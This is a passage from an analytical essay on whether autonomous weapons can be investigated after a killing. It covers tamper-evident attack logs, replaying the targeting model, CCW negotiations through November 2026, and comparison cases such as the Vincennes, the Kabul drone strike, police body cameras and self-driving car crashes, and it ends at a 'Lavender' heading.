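Jamming interferes less with keeping records than with controlling a drone. An operator who steers by video needs a continuous picture with little delay, but a record is just as useful if it arrives in fragments or through another drone. A link too poor for remote control may therefore still preserve some evidence. If the enemy blocks the link entirely, only the drone's own memory or an outside observer can provide a record.

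Clock drift matters more for weapons that stay in place. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 0.07 seconds in an hour, which is negligible for a short flight. In a sentry gun that nobody synchronised for 30 days, the error would reach 52 seconds. If an officer had four seconds to approve a shot, investigators comparing the gun's log with the officer's terminal could not tell whether the approval came before or after the shot. Numbering the entries would not solve this, because it preserves their order only within a single device.

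Engineers can protect a log against tampering by including in each entry a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate the hashes in all the later ones. The weapon also signs the entries with a secret key held in a protected chip. Investigators check the signatures with the matching public key, so they can detect a replacement made by someone without the secret key.

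A person could still cut off the end of the log, and the remaining entries would match, so the weapon should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the unit. A signature shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the weapon signed it, so if the camera was faulty or an officer entered a false reason for the mission, the signed entry will still contain the error.

The outside recipient could be a military prosecutor or an inspectorate that does not answer to the commander. It should hold copies of the logs and settings, the public keys, and a register of every weapon launched. The register matters because a unit hiding an attack may find it easier to lose the whole log than to forge one. Encryption could protect military secrets in the stored files, but the unit must not hold the only key, just as the riot unit in Munich should not have chosen which of its own footage to keep.

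Engineers could prevent a weapon from arming unless its recorder works. This seems reasonable at a border post, where guards can use other means while somebody repairs the gun. But soldiers under attack would have good reason to object if a full memory card disabled their defences. A compromise is to let a commander override the lock and to record the override outside the weapon.

### How much data one attack produces

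The amount of data is not a serious obstacle to storage. The following estimate is for an imaginary drone that flies for one hour and attacks once.

| Data | Assumptions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video | One hour at 2 megabits per second | 900 MB |
| Candidates and scores | 10 analyses a second, 10 candidates in each, 50 bytes per candidate | 18 MB |
| Position, commands, link and abort status | 5 kilobytes per second | 18 MB |
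| Exact images the software analysed | Last 30 seconds, 10 images a second, 640 × 640 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel | 369 MB |
| **Total** | | **about 1.3 GB** |

A 32-gigabyte memory card would hold about 24 such flights. The table includes the exact images because compression changes small details, and the software might score a compressed copy differently. Saving them for the whole hour would take 44 gigabytes, so it makes sense to keep only those from around the attack.

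Transmission is harder. If ten seconds pass between the selection of the farmer and the impact, the drone has that long to send three images, compressed to half their size without losing detail, and the last 30 seconds of its other logs. Together these take up about 2.1 megabytes and require a link of 1.7 megabits per second, nearly as much as live video. If jamming cuts the link to 50 kilobits per second, sending them would take almost six minutes.

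A much smaller packet could still get through. A compressed picture of the farmer might take 15 kilobytes, and the score, settings, position and latest hash another 5. At 50 kilobits per second, the drone could send the packet in 3.2 seconds. Investigators could see from it that the man was holding a spade, although they could not repeat the software's analysis exactly. An auditable drone should therefore send the small packet first and use any remaining time for the full images.

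If the packet reached an operator, it would arrive nearly seven seconds before impact. Relatives might ask why nobody stopped the attack, and the answer would depend on whether a command could reach the weapon over the same poor link.

### Running the model again

If the exact images and the model survive, investigators can replay the attack by running the model on the images. If the replay gives the farmer 88%, as the log does, that is good evidence that the log is genuine and the hardware worked normally. If it gives him 20%, something else went wrong, such as a memory fault, a different model or a forged entry.

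Software that follows people from one image to the next stores information about earlier images, so an accurate replay has to start early enough to reproduce that information. Different processors may also round numbers differently. This hardly matters for a score of 88%, but a score of 85.01% on the drone might become 84.99% in a laboratory and fall below the 85% threshold. The army should therefore keep a set of the original hardware and check before deployment that replays give consistent results.

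The model must also stay the same during the mission, or the army must save each change. The GGE's December 2025 draft would help, because under it states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

Investigators can then change the images to see what affected the score. If the score drops from 88% to 35% when they erase the spade's blade but hardly changes when they erase the handle, they can conclude that the blade contributed to the error. They can also test whether a threshold of 95% would have spared the farmer, and run the model on a thousand pictures of people with farm tools to find out how often it makes this mistake.

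None of this yields the kind of reason a soldier could give, such as that the man came out of an enemy trench holding something long at his hip. A lawyer can ask whether the soldier really saw this, and whether it justified the belief that the man was a fighter. A neural network computes its score by multiplying and adding a very large number of values, few of which correspond to anything a lawyer would recognise, such as "trench" or "hostile". The replay shows that the blade raised the score, but not that the software classified the blade as a gun barrel, or represented anything like a barrel at all.

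Tools meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned values with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same highlights. A more advanced model could explain its score in ordinary language, but the explanation would be another output, and investigators would have to find out whether it described what actually produced the score.

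A lawyer can still assess the decisions of the people who chose the weapon. If the replay tests show that the model mistakes one farm tool in twenty for a rifle, the lawyer can ask whether the army ran similar tests, and why the commander sent the drone over farmland. This may be enough for most legal purposes, because the law judges people, not software. But it is not enough if the duty to investigate requires a reason for selecting this particular man, as the UN Human Rights Committee's wording on "targeting certain individuals" may suggest. If so, a drone with perfect records would still fail the audit-or-human rule if it relied on a model of this kind.

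### Recorders for robots and cars

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the robot sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could find out why an accident happened.

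Aviation is only a partial model for weapons. Under international rules, air accident investigators try to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame, which encourages crews to speak openly. An investigation under the right to life, however, must be able to lead to punishment. Officers who expect a recorder to be used against them have a motive to disable it, so a weapon's recorder needs stronger protection against tampering than an aircraft's.

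Cars already have a binding standard for recording what an automated system does. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. Among other events, the car must log when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second. If several events share a time stamp, the log must show their order. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity, and new entries may overwrite the oldest ones when the memory is full.

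This log mainly helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control. A similar log would suit the drones in Ukraine that lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it, since a few bytes could record when the software took over. But the regulation's log does not include the camera images, so a weapon that met only this standard would leave the farmer's relatives without an explanation.

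### The EU's AI Act and the American directive

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most systems, it describes the purposes of the logs but leaves the details open. But systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. The requirement to log that input is very similar to requiring a weapon to keep the image that led to an attack.

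The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a drone built only for combat is exempt. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a military system is covered if it is used for another purpose, such as law enforcement, even temporarily. The imaginary border gun might then count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes detecting people for border control. A government could reply that guarding the border is national security. The Act was not written with armed sentry guns in mind, and the outcome would depend on how courts interpreted the exclusion.

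The United States has a policy specifically for weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes the original 2012 version, which required weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 revision kept this standard and tied the use of AI in weapons to the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be "traceable".

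For the department, traceability means that staff understand the technology and that methods, data sources and design documents can be audited. This would help investigators learn how engineers built the drone's model, but not what the camera captured before the attack on the farmer. The 2023 directive does not list any records that a weapon must keep for each attack.

That version may not last. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to a report for China's Xinhua news agency (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The government had not published a new version by late September.

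### The UN expert group's text

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its expert group, the GGE, spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any state can block proposed wording.

The December 2025 draft required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of the law of war, but it did not require record-keeping or mention traceability. An army could set up such a mechanism even if its weapons saved no data for investigators to use. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online meeting in January noticed that earlier wording on predictability,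 traceability and reliability was missing. In March, Stop Killer Robots told the group in *Box IV* (2026) that people need traceability, among other things, to understand a weapon's effects.

The wording returned in the draft report of July 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it, along with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC defended both provisions as a way to implement the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks, and did not connect them with investigations.

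States then disagreed about what "traceable" meant. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 2 September, records the British view that the term generally concerns the ability to reconstruct an AI system's lifecycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, not tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The United Kingdom suggested using only "explainability" because it considered the two ideas so close. Spain and Peru wanted to keep both terms.

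Under the British interpretation, a duty of traceability would cover some of what investigators need, including the model and the logic that led to the attack, but not clearly who set the search area or whether the abort function worked. If the group dropped "traceability" and kept only "explainability", even the duty to save the images might be in doubt, because a weapon can display an explanation and then delete it.

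Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security made a more practical proposal at the same meeting. They noted that traceability was the concept least represented in the rest of the draft, and that it would be most useful in the paragraph on investigations. They suggested adding that states "should retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to recount and review how the weapons functioned. This is very close to the records rule, but weaker, because it uses "should" and does not require that anyone outside the army receive the logs.

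Other speakers discussed who should investigate. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", while Mozambique wanted each state to decide how its mechanisms would work. Ukraine said the duty to ensure effective investigations reflects customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined, and that it is not exclusively an internal matter.

The text changed a great deal on the last day. Xinhua, relaying an investigation by The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting. The two countries secured the removal of requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users take ethical considerations into account. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also secured the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by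 AI. Neither report mentions traceability, but it had been in the same subparagraph as predictability and reliability, so it may have been removed with them.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Shortly before, according to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A replay could still be possible under this reading, because investigators need the finished model and the stored images, which a state's own prosecutors could hold without passing anything to other governments. Turkey's reading would be a greater obstacle to an international inquiry.

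In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the group's final report did not fully reflect its progress but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes. France said the report still lacked several things, including limits on weapons changing their own mission parameters and the practical implementation of accountability. A detailed duty to keep logs would be part of implementing accountability, so the report probably does not contain one.

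### The November 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

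Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night in detail. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, that word had become "elaborate" and the mention was gone. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), work on the document will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding.

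The conference thus left open whether states must keep records of autonomous attacks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz had warned on its opening day that the existing proposals do not deal with weapons that operate without human control where nobody can observe them, according to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). Logs of these attacks are the ones investigators most need and the hardest to recover.

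A clause on logs might be easier to agree on than a ban, since it would not stop any army from using autonomous weapons. But Russia sees no convincing case for additional restrictions, and Turkey does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law of war to these weapons. An army that already keeps logs could use the exchange to explain what it records and how long it keeps the files.

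## Whether machine killings are easier to investigate than human shootings

A soldier who shoots the wrong person may forget what happened, lie about it or keep quiet to protect a comrade. Some writers therefore expect machine killings to be easier to investigate, provided the machines keep records. If so, the duty to investigate could count in favour of autonomous weapons, and a state might have to explain why it still relied on soldiers' memories.

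### Who makes the claim

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons to expect that robots will one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. One is that a robot working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct objectively and report violations, and its presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

Arkin cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, by the US Army surgeon general's office, to show why this would help. In the survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Some may have been undecided, and people do not always do what they say they would in a survey. Still, the figures give investigators reason to worry about depending on comrades' testimony.

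Arkin's robot observes what soldiers do, but this does not show that it would leave a good record of its own attacks. Arkin lists clearly assigning responsibility for lethal machines among the problems that engineers have yet to solve.

Christof Heyns opposed letting machines decide whom to kill, but he conceded in his 2013 report that robots "can be programmed to leave a digital trail", which might allow better scrutiny than is often possible with soldiers. He proposed a review of footage that would also have covered the deaths of enemy fighters. Akkuş (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, states more flatly that these weapons leave a digital footprint that can help bring criminals to justice. Heyns's wording is better, because a weapon leaves a trail only if somebody programs it to.

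Both writers compare a machine with a recorder to a soldier without one. But an army can also give soldiers cameras and put recorders in piloted aircraft, so the fair comparison is between a recorded machine and a recorded human. Because most of the available evidence concerns human decisions that machines happened to record, it is more informative about the value of recording than of autonomy.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

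On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. The case offers a rare chance to compare a machine's records with its users' memories.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team examined data tapes from the ship that shot down the airliner. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where analysts copied almost all of their contents. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. The only transponder code that the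 ship's Aegis system had received from it was of a type that civilian aircraft use.

Several members of the crew remembered the aircraft descending. A petty officer had reported over the ship's internal circuit, more and more loudly, that it was losing height as it approached. Three others supported him, though they may not have reached that belief independently. Later that day the Vincennes reported to its superiors that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending and sending a military code. Fogarty's team traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's fall into the sea, when it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

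The tapes also helped to explain why the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14. They recorded the buttons that some operators pressed, which showed that the man responsible for identification had selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time his equipment continued to read signals from around the airport, which the Iranian military also used, and it probably picked up a military plane on the ground. He could not have told investigators this because he did not know he had made the mistake.

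Nothing on the tapes explained why the petty officer reported a descent when his own console would have shown a climb. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread the console, or that his listeners might have mistaken distances for altitudes. A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to what they already expect. This remains a hypothesis, but Arkin cites it as a weakness that robots need not share.

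The records also lacked some of the most important evidence. Analysts could not extract data from the system that ran the large displays, so they could not determine what Rogers and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles. Some of the best evidence about Rogers came from people. An officer had jumped up and told him that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers had raised his hand in acknowledgment, which a radar tape could not have recorded. Crew members on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, although their ship had no tapes.

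The tapes settled the facts about altitude, but senior officers still disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had influenced Rogers's decision. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had decided the matter. Crist censured the officer who had passed the report to Rogers without checking it, but the secretary of defense withdrew the censure after Crowe objected.

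The American military held the tapes, investigated its own ship and chose what to publish. The published report omits most of the rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot check Fogarty's opinion that Rogers followed them. The crew had said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters. A warship's position is easy to record, but Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992, four years after the shooting, that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters when it fired.

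### Video that people misread

In two later cases, the people who ordered a strike had been watching video of their target. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces had followed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours because they had intelligence that Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla in an attack, and he was driving one. They mistook the water containers he was carrying for explosives.

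The military at first defended the strike. General Mark Milley, its most senior officer, called it "righteous", and officials cited a second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car. Reporters from The New York Times obtained security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace showing him and his colleagues filling containers with water. On 17 September the military admitted that the strike was a mistake.

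Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, meaning that people interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed. The drone video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought anyone not looking for the child could easily miss it.

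The officers who misread the video before the strike had little time, but those who defended the strike afterwards had the same images for more than two weeks, and it took evidence from outside the military to expose the error. An autonomous drone would also have logged its software's scores, so investigators might have learned exactly when the software classified the containers as explosives. But the suspicion of white Corollas came from intelligence reports, and investigators would still have needed those reports and the people who had assessed them to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

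On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones in Gaza struck three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, within about four minutes, killing seven aid workers. The Israeli army published the results of an inquiry four days later. Soldiers had seen a gunman on an aid lorry that the cars had been escorting, and wrongly believed that gunmen then left in the cars. A drone operator had apparently mistaken a bag for a gun. The charity had put its logo on the cars' roofs, but the drone's camera could not pick it up in the dark.

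The army also found that the charity had cleared its movements in advance, but that the details had not reached the people who directed the strike. Video could show what the operators saw that night, but to find out where the details were lost, investigators had to examine how the army passed on information. If an autonomous weapon had attacked the convoy, its log might have shown that the cars were missing from its list of protected vehicles. Investigators would still have had to find out how information was passed to the people who compiled the list.

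The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders, which is more than happened after the Kabul strike. World Central Kitchen still asked for an independent commission, because it did not believe the army could credibly investigate its own failure.

### What changed when police wore cameras

Police body cameras provide better evidence than individual incidents of how much recordings usually help, because many forces introduced them gradually and kept figures on complaints. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) examines Chicago, where patrol officers in the 22 police districts received cameras at different times between June 2016 and December 2017. This let the researchers compare districts before and after the change with districts that did not yet have cameras. They allowed for lasting differences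 between districts, citywide changes from year to year, and the age, sex and race of the officers and complainants.

The sample contained 2,117 complaints from 2013 to 2020. Investigators "sustained" 422, meaning that the evidence supported the allegation and the officer's conduct was improper. They recorded 856 as "not sustained" because there was too little evidence to decide either way. In the rest, they found that the allegation was false or that the officer had followed the rules.

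When officers had no cameras, investigators sustained 15.4% of complaints. Cameras raised the share by 9.9 percentage points, or about 64%. They had no effect in the first three months, possibly because some complaints filed then concerned incidents from before the officers had cameras.

The effect on undecided cases would measure more directly whether cameras make incidents easier to investigate, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the main model, the decrease was not statistically significant. A second model, which let the effect change over time, showed significant decreases in some periods. The unadjusted share of undecided cases fell from 53% to 18% for Black complainants and from 38% to 16% for white complainants, but cameras may not explain all of this. Chicago also replaced its complaints agency in 2017, and from December of that year every district had cameras, so none was left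 for comparison.

After adjustment, the drop in undecided cases was about 16 points larger for Black complainants than for white ones. A plausible explanation is that investigators had been less willing to believe Black complainants when it was their word against an officer's, and that video made this matter less. If so, recordings might help the relatives of people killed by a foreign army even more, since military investigators often don't speak to the relatives at all.

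Çubukçu and colleagues knew whether officers in a district had cameras, but not whether a camera had recorded a given incident. The benefit of usable footage could therefore be larger than they measured. The complaints they studied ranged from verbal abuse to shootings, so the result may not apply to killings.

Cameras can help investigators even when they do not restrain the police. In a trial in Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear cameras or not and found that the cameras had no significant effect on the use of force or the number of complaints. This result gives some reason to doubt that a weapon's recorder would prevent unlawful killings, though it could still help explain them.

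### Footage that is missing or withheld

Body cameras often fail to record because an officer has to switch them on. Chicago's complaints agency, the Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA), examined this problem in its own investigations from January 2018 to August 2020. In COPA's *Report on Non-Compliance with Body-Worn Camera Regulations* (2021), officers who had started recording late or never started frequently blamed poor training, unfamiliar equipment and uncertainty about when to record. These explanations may well be true, but an officer who had deliberately left the camera off could give the same ones.

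An autonomous weapon has an advantage here because its sensors must be running for it to find a target, and engineers can make it save their data automatically from launch. A commander could still have the recorder disabled, but would usually have to decide to do so before the mission, whereas an officer can fail to start recording during an incident.

Footage helps investigators only if they can get it. The Chicago researchers cite 2020 reporting by Umansky and Simon that New York police withheld video and paper records from the civilian complaints board in at least a couple of cases, although the law required them to cooperate. The board sustained twice as large a share of complaints when its investigators had body-camera footage. The footage may not have caused the difference, because incidents that officers record may differ from those they don't.

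In Chicago, COPA's investigators can view the recordings directly in an online database. ProPublica reports that the agency has used this access to conduct thorough investigations, some of which led to officers being fired. Craig Futterman, a law professor and longtime critic of police oversight in the city, called the investigations the best he had seen there.

COPA's access also made a difference after a Chicago officer shot dead 13-year-old Adam Toledo in March 2021. The police initially called the incident an "armed encounter". Two weeks later they released an edited video with an added arrow, labelled "Firearm", pointing to the boy's hand. According to Route Fifty's *How Chicago became an unlikely leader in body-camera transparency* (2024), COPA released the full footage the same day. The label may have been accurate for the frame the police chose, but the full footage showed that Toledo's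 hands were empty when the officer fired. He appeared to have dropped a gun about a second earlier.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the closest civilian case to machine killings, because they keep detailed logs and have already killed and injured people. Body-camera footage of police shootings cannot show how investigators handle deaths caused by software, because officers decide for themselves whether to shoot.

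On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The next day the local police chief suggested that the crash would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. But the car's data showed that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

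The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake at once, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. A camera inside the car also showed that the safety operator had been looking down for much of the time.

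This case is the strongest support for the claim that machines leave better evidence. No human driver could have said so precisely what they took an object to be in each of the last five seconds before a crash. The NTSB could also explain the failure, because rules that engineers had written caused much of it. If the error had come entirely from a neural network, the log would still have shown the labels changing, but the NTSB would not have had a comparable explanation. The NTSB also relied on access to the car, the road and Uber's staff.

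Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had good records of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met California officials by video call. They tried to play the full video, but the internet connection was poor, and they did not mention the dragging. The state's motor vehicle department later said it had seen the video only up to the first stop, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had meant the video to show what happened without their having to describe it, and found no proof of a plan to deceive.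 In 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether the data existed. In April 2019 a Tesla ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention, so the car was only partly automated.

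Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family that it could not find the data. In 2024 a hacker working with the lawyers recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers. The company blamed clumsiness and denied hiding anything deliberately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

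For years, nobody outside Tesla could tell whether the data had been lost or the company was failing to produce it. A state that operates drones could keep investigators in the same uncertainty more easily than Tesla did, because few courts can order an army to let outsiders examine its servers.

### Which questions machine records answer better

If soldiers also have recorders, the machine's advantage shrinks.

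| Question | Soldier without a recorder | Soldier with a recorder | Autonomous weapon with a recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What physically happened? | Memory and physical traces | Mostly clear, if the camera was on and pointing the right way | Mostly clear, within range of the sensors |
| Who or what chose the target? | Usually clear, unless comrades cover for the shooter | Usually clear | Clear |
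| On what information, and for what reason? | Testimony | Part of the information, with testimony about the reason | The information and the scores, but often no reason that a lawyer could assess |
| Under which rule and authorisation? | Orders and testimony | Orders and testimony | Orders and settings |
| Who set the limits and could have stopped it? | Orders and testimony | Orders, testimony and perhaps recorded radio traffic | Settings and commands, with testimony about what people knew |

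Records are much better than memory for sequence, timing and position. These facts can decide a case, for example when a court has to know whether a warning came before or after a shot. But a soldier's helmet camera can record them too. Only the machine can provide a record of the selection process itself, such as the changing labels in the Uber car or the score that a weapon gave to someone it did not attack.

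That record may still not explain why the machine attacked. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguishes simple automatic weapons from complex ones that leave some doubt about what they will attack and why, even when they work perfectly. People may have to form a hypothesis about the "reasons" for each attack by a complex weapon. Fogarty's team had to infer the reasons of the petty officer on the Vincennes in much the same way, but they could also ask him what he had seen and compare his answer with the tapes.

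People do not always protect themselves when they account for a shooting. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as an Army Ranger officer in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching, so he gave permission to fire. His men fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

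Ramos gave his account seventeen years after the event, so it is subject to the usual errors of memory. He still says whom he believed and why their reports persuaded him, which a recording could not show. He does not explain how his men came to agree on something false. Video from the snipers' scopes might have helped explain that, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions could have changed the outcome. He wants such software to inform soldiers but leave the decision to them.

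Investigators can also learn little from a weapon's records about what people higher up knew. Five days before Herzberg's death, an Uber manager had warned executives by email that the test cars were routinely having accidents, according to the technology news site The Information. The car itself held no evidence of that warning. To find out whether commanders knew about a fault in an autonomous weapon, investigators would likewise have to look in emails, test reports and minutes, and the people who wrote those documents can forget, lie and protect colleagues.

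All this assumes that investigators get the records. The NTSB and COPA are independent bodies that did not have to rely on the goodwill of the people they were investigating. The NTSB could examine Uber's car and question its engineers, and COPA can open police videos without asking the police. Where only the operator holds the data, a machine killing may be harder to investigate than a shooting by a soldier, because the soldier's comrades can decide to talk. The Benavides family's lawyers had the car's computer and a federal court that could put Tesla's employees under oath. The relatives of someone killed by a foreign drone would usually have neither the drone's memory nor a court with power over the army that launched it.

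## Whether a human decision for each killing makes it investigable

Under the fourth premise, a state without an auditable weapon can instead have an identifiable person decide on each killing. Investigators then question that person, as they do after a police shooting. But police officers have usually seen the person they shot, while an officer who approves a target on a list may have seen only what the software displayed.

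### What a person can tell an investigator

A person can answer questions that nobody thought of in advance, while a log contains only what its designers decided to save. For example, if a lamp was shining into the border gun's camera and no sensor recorded it, a guard might still mention it.

Unlike a confidence score of 88%, a person also has a state of mind and can give a reason that a lawyer can compare with the law. State of mind decided both the Stockwell and the Kunduz inquiries.

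### Four conditions

Investigators get these benefits only if the person really made a decision, which requires time, independent information, the authority to refuse and a record of the reasons.

Judging whether an approval was careless requires knowing how long the officer spent with the evidence. A police sniper who has watched a hostage-taker for an hour may decide in half a second, so a short gap between a prompt and a click does not prove carelessness. But if the officer first saw the target when the prompt appeared, that gap was the only time available to examine the evidence. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, argues in MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that targets are not civilian.

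More time helps an officer only if she has something to examine. If her screen shows only the label "handgun", she will know no more after an hour than after four seconds. She needs the image itself, an intercepted call or another source that does not depend on the software. She can still use an opaque source if she can test it. Colonel K. tested his informant by having him called again and again. An officer could likewise treat software as an informant whose tips need checking, and investigators could then assess her checks.

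The authority to refuse has to exist in practice as well as on paper. If an officer can approve a target with one click but must telephone a general to reject it, an approval shows mainly that she chose the easier option. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "double bind" in which an operator is responsible for an outcome without enough authority to affect it.

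The record of reasons matters more for the investigation than for the decision. A careful officer who writes nothing down may decide well, but if she approves dozens of targets a day, she is unlikely to remember one of them when an investigator asks about it a year later. By then she also knows the victim was a civilian, which gives her a motive to remember having had good grounds.

### The officer who can say only that the system recommended it

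A nominal approval, like the four-second one at the border post, can fail all of these conditions and still produce orderly records. If the officer can say only that the system recommended the target, investigators must find out why it did, just as they would if no officer had been involved.

The officer's answer can even make the killing harder to condemn, because the European Court of Human Rights may excuse an honest mistake. If his superiors told him that the software was reliable, he can easily show that he trusted it. Investigators who stop there will learn his state of mind but almost nothing about the death.

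They may also stop too early because they want somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

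The Uber crash in Tempe shows part of this pattern. Investigators found faults in the software and in the company's safety practices, but prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road and she could have braked. An officer who has four seconds to approve a killing on the basis of a label has less control than she had, but his signature makes him just as easy to identify.

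### Lavender

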